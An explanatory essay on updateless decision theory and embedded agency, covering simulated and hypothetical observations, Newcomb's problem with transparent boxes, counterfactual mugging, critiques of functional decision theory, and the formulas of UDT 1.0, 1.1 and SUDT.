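# How to act on observations that might not be real: updateless decision theory and embedded agency

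## What does it mean for an observation to be unreal?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person or a computer program, should choose between actions, given what it wants and believes. In most of the problems that decision theorists study, the agent learns something about its situation and then acts in that situation. In other problems, somebody else forecasts what the agent would do if it learned some particular thing, and acts on the forecast. How the agent would respond can then matter even if it never learns that thing. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai set out in the 2009 forum post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, is a theory of how to choose in such cases. Roughly, an agent that follows UDT acts on the plan that was best by its beliefs before it had observed anything.

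Take an agent in a room with two transparent boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000, and the agent can see the money. It may take the second box alone or take both. Before the agent came in, a predictor forecast what it would do on seeing the second box full, and put the million there only on a forecast that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind. (A predictor is a being or program that forecasts an agent's responses and acts on the forecast; forum posts often call it Omega.)

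The agent sees a full box, but there may not be one in front of it. The predictor had to find out how the agent responds to a full box before deciding whether to fill the real one. It could have built a copy of the agent, shown the copy a full box and watched what it did. The copy would have seen the same thing as the agent while the real box was still empty. The predictor could also have worked out the answer on paper, in which case nobody saw anything. An agent's "input" is the information its decision procedure receives, whether or not that information describes something real. The agent in the room and the copy in the predictor's computer receive the same input, but only the agent in the room has a box in front of it.

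### Newcomb's problem

The room with transparent boxes is a variant of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. In the standard version the agent can see the $1,000, but the other box is opaque. Before the agent chooses, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecasts that the agent will take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it forecasts that the agent will take both. Its forecasts are usually right.

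Two established theories disagree about what to do. Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an act by what the act gives evidence for. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an EDT agent as choosing the act it would most like to learn it had performed. If the forecast is right with probability R for either choice, an agent that takes one box should expect R × $1,000,000, and an agent that takes both should expect $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. At 90% accuracy, these come to $900,000 and $101,000 (Neal, 2026, *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*). Taking one box has the higher expected payoff for any R above 0.5005.

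Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an act only by what it causes. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes one way to apply it, which is to draw the situation as a graph of causes and effects, cut the arrows into the agent's action, set the action by hand and follow the consequences forward. No arrow runs from the agent's choice to the contents of the box, because the predictor acted first. If p is the agent's probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, so a CDT agent takes both.

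The theories can conflict even if the predictor is sometimes wrong. Nozick assumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal thinks Nozick was wrong about this, and several philosophers have discussed versions of the problem in which the predictor is 90% reliable.

In the standard Newcomb problem, the box is closed, so the agent's input is the same whether or not the million is inside. If the box is transparent, the input also includes what the box appears to contain, which may differ from what the real box contains.

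### Three kinds of unreal input

Suppose first that the predictor runs a copy of the participant. In the version Neal analyses, the predictor measures the participant's brain and body in great detail, simulates their deliberation faster than it will happen, and fills the boxes according to the result. Neal takes a functionalist view of consciousness, on which a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. On this view the simulated participant is also conscious, and a participant who is deliberating cannot tell whether they are the original or the simulation. A simulated input is an input that such a copy receives while it runs.

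Neal holds that near-perfect forecasts of human choices are possible only by this method, because a choice may depend on whether an old memory surfaces or a pencil lead breaks in the middle of a calculation. Aaronson had already reached a similar conclusion in a 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. His example is a chooser who recalls an episode at summer camp, counts the letters in three phrases from it, gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. A predictor that can foresee that choice must know about the camp and, by the same reasoning, about anything else the chooser might have relied on. Aaronson concludes that such a predictor contains a copy of the chooser. Neal observes that a program on an ordinary digital computer is easy to copy, because the predictor can duplicate the program's state and run it in the same artificial surroundings on a faster machine.

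A predictor can also work without running a copy of the agent. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where the two groups differ in religion, reading, diet and perhaps in their attitude to Newcomb's problem. A predictor with access to church membership lists, or to everyone's bowling scores, might be right 80% of the time without simulating anyone. A predictor might instead study the agent itself. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher has the source code of an artificial agent and is considering deploying a computer virus and demanding $100 million to stop it. The researcher will go ahead only if fairly sure that the agent would pay. If the agent would refuse, the researcher never releases the virus or makes the demand. The demand is then a merely hypothetical input, one that somebody reasons about but that neither the agent nor any copy receives. Counterfactual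 mugging can have the same structure. In that problem, a predictor's payment after one result of a coin toss depends on what the agent would have handed over after the other. Benja Fallenstein calls the possible person who would receive a merely hypothetical input an "l-zombie", someone whose thinking exists as mathematics but never physically runs.

People disagree about when reasoning about an agent amounts to running it. One commenter on Aaronson's post doubted that predicting a person's behaviour requires a complete emulation. Aaronson answered that he was defining a complete emulation as anything that can predict the person's behaviour, which makes the claim true by definition. The commenter then objected that the predictor has to forecast only one choice, which might involve only a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that the person could base that choice on any memory or feeling,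 so whoever can predict it should be able to predict the rest of their behaviour too. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) raise the possibility that an agent should identify even with a forecast that involves no literal simulation, because only behaviour or function matters to whether something counts as oneself. Anyone who accepts that will treat many hypothetical inputs like simulated ones. The distinction is still clear enough at the extremes, such as between a full emulation and a bowling score.

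The remaining kind of unreal input depends on the agent's policy, a rule that assigns a response to every input the agent might receive. With transparent boxes, there are two inputs, a full box and an empty one, and two responses to each, so there are four policies. The forum post *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* names them. The last column of the table below shows what each policy earns if the predictor always correctly predicts how the agent would respond to a full box.

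| Policy | Response to a full box | Response to an empty box | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | Take it alone | Take it alone | Box full, $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxer | Take both | Take both | Box empty, $1,000 |
| Conformist | Take it alone | Take both | Box full, $1,000,000 |
| Rebel | Take both | Take it alone | Box empty, $0 |

A two-boxer or a rebel never faces a full box in this setting. For these agents "the box is full" is an impossible input, meaning one that describes a situation the agent's own policy rules out. The predictor must still consider this input, because it is forecasting the agent's response to it. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, another forum post, makes sense of this by asking what the agent's decision procedure returns when it receives a certain input, which is an ordinary question about a procedure. Asking what the agent would do in an impossible situation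 would instead assume a contradiction, from which anything follows.

It matters that the forecast is about one named input, because a predictor that tried to match whatever the agent ends up doing would fail with the rebel, who takes both boxes when the forecast was one box and one box when the forecast was both. With the conformist, either forecast would be right, as Neal also notes. The same problem arises when a predictor announces its forecast to the agent. If the agent's policy is to do the opposite of whatever it hears, it can never hear an accurate forecast.

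An impossible input can also be simulated or hypothetical. If the predictor shows a full box to a simulated copy of a two-boxer, the copy receives an input that no real two-boxer will ever receive. An input is simulated if a copy of the agent receives it and hypothetical if nothing does. In either case, it is also impossible if the situation it reports could not be real given the agent's policy.

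Unreal inputs in the predictor problems differ from ordinary errors of the senses because the contents of a real box can depend on how the agent responds to an input that is not real. An agent with bad eyesight may mistake an empty box for a full one, but it is still a single agent in a single real room, and it can allow for the error by giving some probability to having misread the scene. The predictor did not fill the box according to how the agent responds to blurred vision. General scepticism about the external world supposes that there may be no room at all, in which case the agent's response need not affect anything real. Neal sets aside a local version of this doubt, that the whole Newcomb scenario is unreal, with no actual participant and no money. He concedes that it would be a serious concern for anyone who knew that the predictor could simulate their thoughts. In the predictor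 problems, a simulated copy cannot pick up any money, but its choice determines what the agent in the real room will find. Aaronson accordingly assumes that a simulated chooser still wants to maximise the real one's earnings.

### Before and after the observation

An agent's prior beliefs are the probabilities it gives to possible worlds before observing anything. To update, the agent sets the probability of each world that conflicts with its observations to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to one. It then chooses using these new probabilities. Suppose it gives 0.6 to a world where the box is empty, 0.3 to one where the predictor filled it on purpose, and 0.1 to one where an assistant filled it by mistake. When the agent sees a full box, it sets the first probability to zero and divides the other two by their sum, 0.4, which gives 0.75 and 0.25.

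The difficult part is deciding which worlds conflict with the observation. If the agent has learned that a full box stands in the real room, it must rule out the empty-box world. If it has learned only that its decision procedure received the input "full box", an empty-box world in which the predictor ran a copy of that procedure may still be possible, because the procedure received the same input there.

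One can also evaluate a policy ex ante, using only the agent's beliefs before it observes anything. The policy that does best on this evaluation is ex ante optimal. Cooper and colleagues describe it as the policy the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, possibly hypothetical, time. In one of their examples, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability 0.75 if the agent takes one box and 0.25 if it takes both. One-boxing then has an expected value of $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000, so one-boxing is ex ante optimal.

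The choice of earlier time can matter. If the predictor made its forecast from the agent's DNA at birth, no later commitment can cause a different forecast, so a CDT agent would still commit to taking both boxes. Cooper and colleagues avoid this complication by using an evidential notion of ex ante value. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that, for most decisions, picking a policy in advance gives the same result as updating first and then picking an act. The two methods can give different results when the agent's response to one input affects what happens in worlds where it receives another.

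### Agents outside and inside their worlds

So far the agent has had a definite set of inputs, and the only question has been whether they are real. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why even a definite set of inputs is hard to guarantee. It describes a man named Alexei playing a video game. He learns about the game only from the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function that turns button presses into pixels. He can keep a model of the whole game in his head, and he doesn't need to think about himself because he is not in the game.

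Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic". Their main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which considers every computable environment that could be producing its inputs. AIXI is uncomputable, so it cannot be part of any environment it considers. Meulemans and colleagues call agents "decoupled" if they treat their policies as separate from the world they predict. They propose instead an agent that forms beliefs about whole universes that contain it, so it has to predict its own actions as well as its perceptions.

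Emmy, the other character in *Embedded Agency*, is an embedded agent, meaning she lives in the world she is trying to influence. She is smaller than her environment and made of the same sort of parts, which she can reason about and change. She also lacks well-defined input and output channels, and this trait bears most directly on unreal observations.

The problem arises because Emmy's world is larger than she is and can contain copies of her. Suppose Emmy is in the room and the predictor's computer holds a copy of her. Emmy sees the input "full box" with her eyes, while the copy receives it as data that the predictor has written into a simulation. The same procedure handles both inputs and, if the copy is accurate, returns the same answer. That answer moves Emmy's hand in the room, but in the computer it determines whether the predictor puts $1,000,000 in a box, and therefore what Emmy will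 later see. Her decision procedure thus receives inputs and produces outputs in two places, and its output in the computer affects its input in the room. She cannot tell from the input which place she is in, because the predictor has made the two inputs alike. Alexei does not have this problem, because his game contains no second Alexei whose button presses affect what appears on his screen.

Exact duplicates are the clearest case, but a predictor may instead have a rough model of Emmy that gives her answer most of the time. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent has full "logical control" over exact copies of itself, and less over approximate ones as the correlation weakens, but they leave open how this would work. The copies also don't have to be built on purpose. Meulemans and colleagues point out that agents can resemble each other because they share an origin, as AI systems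 built from the same base model do, or because they independently arrived at similar solutions to similar tasks.

The physical boundary of an agent can also be uncertain. Soares and Fallenstein describe a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a genetic algorithm was supposed to evolve an oscillating circuit. The algorithm instead used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A designer who had listed the circuit's inputs beforehand would have left those signals out. An agent that spreads itself over several machines raises the same problem on a larger scale. To define a policy as a map from observations to actions, Soares and Fallenstein therefore have to assume that someone has already identified the agent's observations.

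## How can a response to something that never happens change what does happen?

When an agent's possible inputs are clear, we can sometimes calculate the exact value of its response to an input it never receives.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes an honest predictor, Omega, who tells an agent that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks the agent for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would pay the $100 on tails. The agent's decision now will have no other consequences.

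If the coin comes up heads instead, Omega doesn't ask for anything. It works out whether the agent would have paid $100 if asked, and gives the agent $10,000 only if it would have. The agent's response to a request it never receives therefore determines whether it gets the $10,000. One commenter on Nesov's post imagines Omega apologising to somebody in this position, explaining that it would have paid them but they refused when it simulated the request. The commenter says anyone who heard this would wish they had been the sort of person who pays.

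Before the toss, the two results are equally likely. The average value of a policy of paying on tails is

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950.

A policy of refusing has an expected value of $0, since no money changes hands whichever way the coin lands. But once the coin has come up tails, paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing. Nesov presents both calculations and asks whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit is an example of winning.

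The post rules out several easier reasons to pay. The agent will never meet Omega again, so it has no reputation to protect. It first hears of the game after the toss, so it could not have committed to paying beforehand. Some people might pay because they accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which another version of them may really be collecting the $10,000. Nesov therefore stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all those worlds.

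Another commenter offers a more familiar comparison. Only two tickets remain in a lottery with a $10,000 prize, and one of them must win. You are out, so your friend Bob spends $100 on a ticket for you, picks the wrong one, and later asks for his money back. Two readers said they would repay him. Others answered that you and Bob are still friends, and that the commenter hadn't specified whether Bob would have kept the winnings from a friend who wouldn't have repaid him. Unless he would have, your willingness to repay has no effect on what happens if the ticket wins.

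The $4,950 figure also depends on what else the agent might have met. A commenter invents "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Let p be the prior probability of meeting No-mega rather than Omega. Refusing is then worth p × $10,000 and paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about 0.33. An agent that thought the two equally likely should plan to refuse. Nesov's calculation takes Omega's offer as given, and commenters disagreed about whether an agent that judges by its prior beliefs can justifiably do that.

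### Keeping a card secret

Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game that raises the same issue without Omega. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is, so she wants p to be as low as possible. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high.

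These penalties give Bob a reason to state his real belief. If he thinks the card is high with probability b, his expected loss is b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p², which is smallest when p = b. He sits in the next room and can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob says p = 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that she has a high card whenever she doesn't show it. He then says p = 1, and she loses $1. High and low cards are equally likely, so she loses 50 cents on average with this policy. If she never shows her card, Bob learns nothing and says p = 1/2, and she loses (1/2)² dollars, or 25 cents, every time. Showing only high cards, or showing every card, also costs her 50 cents on average, because Bob can again tell which card she has.

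With a low card, then, Alice gives up 25 cents by keeping quiet, but the same policy means she loses 75 cents less if she draws a high card. Demski and Garrabrant call the game equivalent to counterfactual mugging, with the low card corresponding to tails. Alice plays only once, so she isn't keeping quiet for the sake of later rounds. An official follows a similar policy by refusing to confirm or deny a rumour even when a denial would be true and convenient, although officials usually have future rumours to consider too.

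### Transparent boxes with a fallible predictor

With a perfect predictor, an agent whose policy is to take both boxes never sees the million. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) analyze a version in which the predictor is right 99% of the time. Their theory, functional decision theory (FDT), is a close relative of UDT in which the agent chooses the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure, or an accurate model of it, runs. The table shows the results for an agent that takes both boxes whenever the second one is empty.

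| Response to a full box | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take it alone | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

An agent that can already see the million chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. CDT recommends taking both boxes, as it does in the standard Newcomb problem. EDT now recommends the same, because the agent's choice no longer gives any evidence about what is in the box. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) represent the problem as a graph in which the agent's policy affects the prediction, and the prediction affects both what the agent sees and what it earns. An agent that treats the observed prediction as fixed leaves out the benefit a good policy would have brought by changing that prediction. They find that even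 a version of CDT would take one box if it chose a policy without conditioning on what it observes, so the advice to leave the $1,000 doesn't need a new account of causation in this problem.

The extra $10 in the average payoff for taking one box comes from the agent's response to an empty box. When the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty, an agent that can see this takes the $1,000 too. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) observes that FDT therefore does slightly better with transparent boxes than with an opaque one. An EDT agent does much worse when the boxes are transparent. With a blindfold on, it would take one box and average $990,000, so it should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold before the predictor makes its forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a serious fault, because a rational agent should never expect to be harmed by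 accurate information that it is free to ignore.

### Payoffs that depend on another branch

In each problem, what the agent gets in one branch (one way the situation might turn out) depends on how it would respond in another. If the coin lands heads, Omega pays according to how the agent would respond to tails. When Alice stays silent with a high card, Bob interprets her silence by what she would do with a low one. A fair coin or an evenly divided pack makes the two branches equally likely. Before the coin is flipped or the card is dealt, a response that costs c in the branch where the agent makes it and brings g in the other is therefore worth choosing if g is greater than c. In the mugging, c is $100 and g is $10,000, while in the card game they are 25 and 75 cents.

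The transparent boxes differ slightly from Omega's request for payment, because the agent's policy changes how likely it is to end up in each branch. A policy of leaving the $1,000 behind raises the chance of finding the second box full from 1% to 99%. This also makes the policy easier to accept, since an agent that follows it usually leaves the same room with $1 million. An agent that pays Omega knows it will never get anything in return. Someone could therefore leave the $1,000 and still refuse to pay Omega without contradiction, for instance by holding that a good response must at least benefit the agent in the world where the agent makes it.

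Once an agent has made its observation, it must use an observation counterfactual to see the value of these policies. This is a supposition about what would follow if it had observed something else. Alice uses one when she holds a low card and asks what Bob would conclude from her silence if the card were high. An agent that updates has no use for such suppositions, because it has already given the other branch a probability of zero. The more familiar action counterfactual is a supposition about what would follow if the agent acted otherwise than it will. Yudkowsky and Soares combine the two in the case of transparent boxes, where an agent looking at the million should suppose that if it were to take both boxes, it would probably have seen an empty box instead.

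### The argument from commitment

Even a CDT agent can see the value of these policies in advance. If it learns about the transparent boxes before the predictor makes a forecast, it will bind itself to take only the full box, because doing so will cause the predictor to put the money there. Yudkowsky and Soares build an argument on this.

1. Before the observation arrives, the agent prefers the policy of paying Omega, hiding the card or leaving the $1,000.
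2. If it could bind itself to that policy at that time, it would.
3. Binding helps only because it makes the agent respond in a way that others can foresee, so an agent that would predictably respond in that way without being bound gets the same benefit.
4. The correct theory of choice should not advise an agent to stop using it.

So the correct theory should have the agent pay Omega, hide the card and leave the $1,000, whether or not it committed to doing so in advance.

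Nesov gives the example of an agent that binds itself by signing a contract with a third party, under which it forfeits $1,000 if it ever refuses Omega's request. Paying $100 would then be cheaper than refusing, even after the coin had come up tails. In the mugging itself, the agent never gets the chance to sign such a contract. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that contracts take foresight and cost money. An agent doesn't need either if it simply acts as it would have committed itself to act.

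Soares and Fallenstein support the last premise with an example in which CDT advises an agent to replace CDT. A CDT agent that can rewrite its own code is about to be copied, and will then play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the agent keeps its present code, both versions will defect and it will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate before it is copied, the copy will inherit the change and the agent will get 2, so CDT recommends the rewrite.

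Once the copy exists, though, a change to the agent no longer causes a change to the copy, so CDT recommends leaving the code alone and defecting. More generally, a CDT agent that can rewrite itself will prepare for future predictions based on its rewritten code, but not for predictions based on an earlier version. Soares and Fallenstein vary their computer virus example so that the researcher took the agent's original code before the agent could rewrite itself. The virus would cost the agent $150 million and the researcher demands $100 million, so they calculate that the agent might pay up to $49 million to avoid being modified to refuse the demand. They count this as another fault in CDT. It also limits the argument from commitment, because a CDT agent that uses CDT to choose a replacement theory will not end up with UDT.

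Some causal decision theorists reject the fourth premise. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Burgess and Joyce accept that CDT gives different advice at different times and hold that this is rational. One can also question whether an agent that wants to be bound should act as if it were. A contract works by penalizing refusal, and an agent that never signed one faces no such penalty. The mugging adds a further difficulty, because there was never a time when the agent knew the rules but not the result, so the earlier viewpoint is imaginary. That viewpoint is even harder to imagine if Omega tossed the coin before the agent existed, or used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

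### After the coin has landed

The opposing view is that the agent should choose among the results it can still bring about. After tails, it can keep $100 or give it up. In front of a full box, it can have $1,001,000 or $1,000,000. It may be sorry that the coin landed tails, or glad that the predictor expected a different choice, but neither feeling gives it a reason to give up money.

Wolfgang Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects to FDT with an example of blackmail. You have a secret that would ruin you, and you can keep it hidden by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again. FDT tells you to refuse, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane because "Not being blackmailed isn't on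 the table" when you are already being blackmailed.

FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer is good enough at predicting who will pay. Suppose ruin is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, and the blackmailer always approaches people who would pay. A policy of paying then costs $1. A policy of refusing has an expected cost of $1,000,000 times the probability that the blackmailer mistakenly approaches someone who would refuse. Before you know whether you'll be blackmailed, refusing is therefore the better policy only if that probability is less than one in a million. Schwarz's example needs a predictor about that accurate, but his objection applies whenever this calculation favours refusing and the agent already faces the demand.

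MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, states the opposing view as a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. An agent that knows which situation it is in, and exactly what each act will bring, should choose the act with the highest payoff. He tests functional decision theory (FDT) against this principle with a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only because she predicted you would take the right one. She left a note saying so. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, and nobody will ever predict your behaviour again.

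FDT says to take the left box. Evaluated in advance, a policy of taking the right box costs $100 almost every time, while a policy of taking the left box costs nothing except in the one case in a trillion trillion where the predictor is wrong and you die. Taking the left box is therefore the better policy unless avoiding that death is worth more than $10²⁶. But you are in the exceptional case, and you can see the bomb. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) holds that if we grant that the agent and the predictor depend on the same function, one-boxing in Newcomb's problem follows. Bomb already allows for such a dependence, because the predictor ran a simulation, but MacAskill denies that this dependence gives you any reason to take the left box and burn.

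In a symmetrical version of counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other result. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 on either result, while one that always refuses gets nothing. The paying agent does better in the world it is actually in, so a critic can't dismiss the benefit as merely counterfactual. This doesn't settle the original problem, however. An EDT agent might pay in the symmetrical version even after updating, because its decision on tails is good evidence of what it would have done on heads.

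### What makes advice good?

The two sides can agree on all of these sums but judge advice differently. Supporters of the argument from commitment judge it by how well an agent that follows it can expect to do, given its beliefs before the observation, so they count branches that the agent now knows it isn't in. Opponents judge it by what it achieves once the agent receives it, given everything the agent then knows. By the supporters' standard, choosing a policy can never be worse than updating first because, as Soares and Fallenstein point out, an agent that selects policies can always pick one whose responses match those that updating would recommend. Opponents can accept this proof without changing their minds, because it measures success by an average that includes branches they think the agent should ignore.

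MacAskill allows for both standards by distinguishing acts from procedures for choosing them. A procedure can be the best one to have even if it sometimes selects a bad act, so a person might want to be someone who pays Omega and still be making a mistake by paying. Schwarz similarly separates how to design a successful agent from what the agent should do. He would solve much of the design problem by changing what the agent wants. An agent proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to paying a blackmailer will refuse under ordinary CDT, and blackmailers will leave it alone. It would still take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

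Yudkowsky and Soares don't accept that the best procedure could keep recommending the wrong acts. They ask whether anyone would hide decision theory textbooks from a beloved daughter in case she adopted the correct theory and did worse. Schwarz replies that any theory can do badly in the wrong surroundings, such as when somebody sets out to punish people who follow FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares would exclude such cases as unfair, because a fair problem rewards agents only for what they do in it, not for how they decide. They admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. If somebody punishes everyone who acts as an FDT agent would, they are responding only to behaviour, but the problem still seems rigged against FDT.

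The critics' standard also requires the agent to know which branch it is in. Schwarz's reader can see the million, and MacAskill stipulates that the person facing the bomb is certain of what will happen. But MacAskill's predictor simulated that person, and if she showed the simulation the same note, it read the note with no real bomb in front of it. Soares and Fallenstein say that an agent that chooses by policy acts, in a sense, as if it can't tell whether it is observing a threat or is only part of the blackmailer's prediction.

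## How does updateless decision theory choose without deciding whether its input is real?

An agent that follows UDT can choose how to respond to a demand without working out how likely it is to be real rather than a blackmailer's prediction of one. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai imagines being a program that has received an input and must return an output. The program compares its possible outputs by what would happen if it returned each one wherever that input occurs.

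### Choosing an output for an input

Dai calls the program S. It has access to its own source code and to a string X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and it has to return a string Y. Some consequences of returning Y are direct, in that any other program that runs S on input X gets Y back and carries on from there. Dai calls these computational consequences.

S's output also has logical consequences for programs that never run S. Such a program might use a different routine that always gives the same answers, so if S returns Y on X, that routine does too. A routine can also match S only partially, by giving just the first bit of its output or agreeing with it only on some inputs. A predictor that simulates an agent runs S itself, while one that reasons about the agent's source code uses something more like a routine that matches S. In both cases, the forecast depends on what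 S returns.

Dai then treats the physical universe as a program that contains S. Since S may not know which universe it is in, its designers give it a list of world programs to care about and a utility function that rates the ways they could run. In the room with transparent boxes, one world program runs S on the input "full box" in two places, the agent's head and the predictor's computer. S doesn't have to find out which place it is in, because it returns the same output in both.

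To compare outputs, S has to estimate what would happen if it returned each of them, although it will return only one. Dai assumes that a "mathematical intuition" supplies the probabilities, and leaves open how to build one. Another open problem is how to translate preferences about the physical universe into preferences about programs.

The post presents counterfactual mugging as a few lines of code. If the coin lands tails, the code runs S on Omega's request, and if it lands heads, the code runs Omega's routine for predicting S (the coin is labelled as in Nesov's version). S compares its possible outputs by the average balance across heads and tails. It should pay if doing so raises the chance of getting the $10,000 on heads by more than one percentage point, so Omega doesn't need to predict very well.

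S receives the request only on tails, but it still counts the heads run at full weight, which an agent that updates would not do. In Dai's theory, S can ignore a world program only if that program never runs S on the request and doesn't otherwise depend on how S would respond to it. The heads run depends on that response through Omega's forecast, so S can't ignore it.

### Two copies with different numbers

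This first version, now called UDT 1.0, chooses an output for one input at a time. Dai had assumed that choosing the best output for each input would produce the best overall policy, but in 2010 he found an apparent counterexample. In it, Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing otherwise.

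Choosing A on 1 and B on 2 would work. But the copy that receives 1 needs to know what the same program chooses on 2 to work out what follows from choosing A. If it supposes that the other copy will choose the same letter, it earns nothing with either A or B. If it supposes that the other copy will choose the opposite letter, it earns $10 with either, so it has no reason to prefer one and may as well choose A. The other copy can reason the same way and also choose A, and then neither gets any money.

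Dai's revised version, UDT 1.1, considers every possible map from inputs to outputs before it uses the input it received. This game has four such maps. The two that give the same letter for both numbers earn nothing, and the other two earn $10 for each copy. The program picks one of the best maps by a fixed rule, such as taking the first on its list, and only then looks up the output for its number. Both copies run the same program, so they pick the same map and choose different letters.

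McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives exact formulas for both versions. Let E be a possible history of all the world programs, U(E) its utility, and M the mathematical intuition. When UDT 1.0 receives input X, it gives each output Y the value

Σ_E M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

where M(X, Y, E) is the probability that history E would occur if the program returned Y on X. UDT 1.1 gives each map f the value

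Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E),

where M(f, E) is the probability that E would occur if the program followed f. It then applies the best map to its input. The input doesn't appear anywhere in the second formula. As McAllister points out, a program that remembers its best map never has to calculate an expected utility again, whatever it goes on to receive.

UDT 1.0 can succeed in the copying game if its mathematical intuition already favours A on 1 and B on 2, but then the intuition's designer has done the coordinating. UDT 1.1 coordinates as part of the choice, although this depends on the two copies having the same code and preferences. If two differently written programs received the symbols ♠ and ♣ instead of numbers, they might list the maps in different orders, settle on different ones and choose the same letter. Dai suspected that agents with different code and preferences might not always be able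 to reach a good and fair result just by reasoning about how their choices correlate, since this hadn't been enough even for an agent and its copy.

A commenter on the 2009 post had already suggested something close to UDT 1.1. The commenter's program returns the output its creator would have listed for its input if the creator had had enough time and computing power to write a giant table of the best output for every input. Another reader proposed the name "pass the buck" decision theory.

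### A simpler formula

For small problems, one can leave out the world programs altogether. Benja Fallenstein does this in the forum post *SUDT*, short for "simple updateless decision theory". The post describes a decision problem by listing the possible worlds, their prior probabilities, the situations in which the agent has to act and the actions open to it in each. It also needs a rule for the outcome of following any given policy in any given world. If P(w) is the prior probability of world w, and U(w, f) is the utility of the outcome when the agent follows policy f there, the agent should choose the policy with the highest value of

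V(f) = Σ_w P(w) × U(w, f).

In counterfactual mugging there are two worlds, and the agent has to act in only one situation, when Omega asks for the money.

| World | Prior probability | Policy: pay if asked | Policy: refuse if asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Omega doesn't ask | 0.5 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Tails, Omega asks | 0.5 | −$100 | $0 |
| Value of the policy | | $4,950 | $0 |

The agent can fill in this table and choose a policy without working out whether the request is real. The table is the same whether Omega forecasts by running a copy of the agent or by reasoning from its source code, because an agent that would pay gets $10,000 on heads in both cases. An agent that receives the request may be the original or a copy, and the coin may have landed heads or tails, but the agent pays because paying is the better policy.

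*Another attempt to explain UDT*, a forum post from 2010, recommends acting as if there were no fact of the matter about which copy one is: "You're all your copies at once." An agent can follow this advice and still have opinions about where it is. Fallenstein allows that updated probabilities may be the right ones for satisfying curiosity about the world, even in problems where using them to calculate expected utility leads to the wrong choice.

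The formula is simple partly because it takes the hard parts as given. It needs to be told how each policy turns out in each world, which the mathematical intuition supplies in UDT 1.1. Each world also has to settle every chance event in advance. A commenter asked what would happen if Omega tossed a coin only because the agent had acted in a certain way. To cover this case, each world can specify how the coin would land if Omega tossed it. The prior is also taken as given, and *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* warns that an agent with a bad prior might follow a stupid strategy forever.

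The formula also doesn't specify the agent's preferences, and another commenter used this to defend refusing Omega. Suppose an agent asked for $100 on tails cares only about what happens in the world it is in. It gives every outcome on heads the same utility, so the $10,000 gives it no reason to pay, and under the formula it refuses. Fallenstein accepted this result because a decision theory shouldn't dictate what agents value. But an agent that does care about the heads world chooses differently under the formula than it would by updating, so the choice between the two methods still matters. Fallenstein also conceded that one could reinterpret updating as a change in what the agent values, and that the case for paying needed an answer to this.

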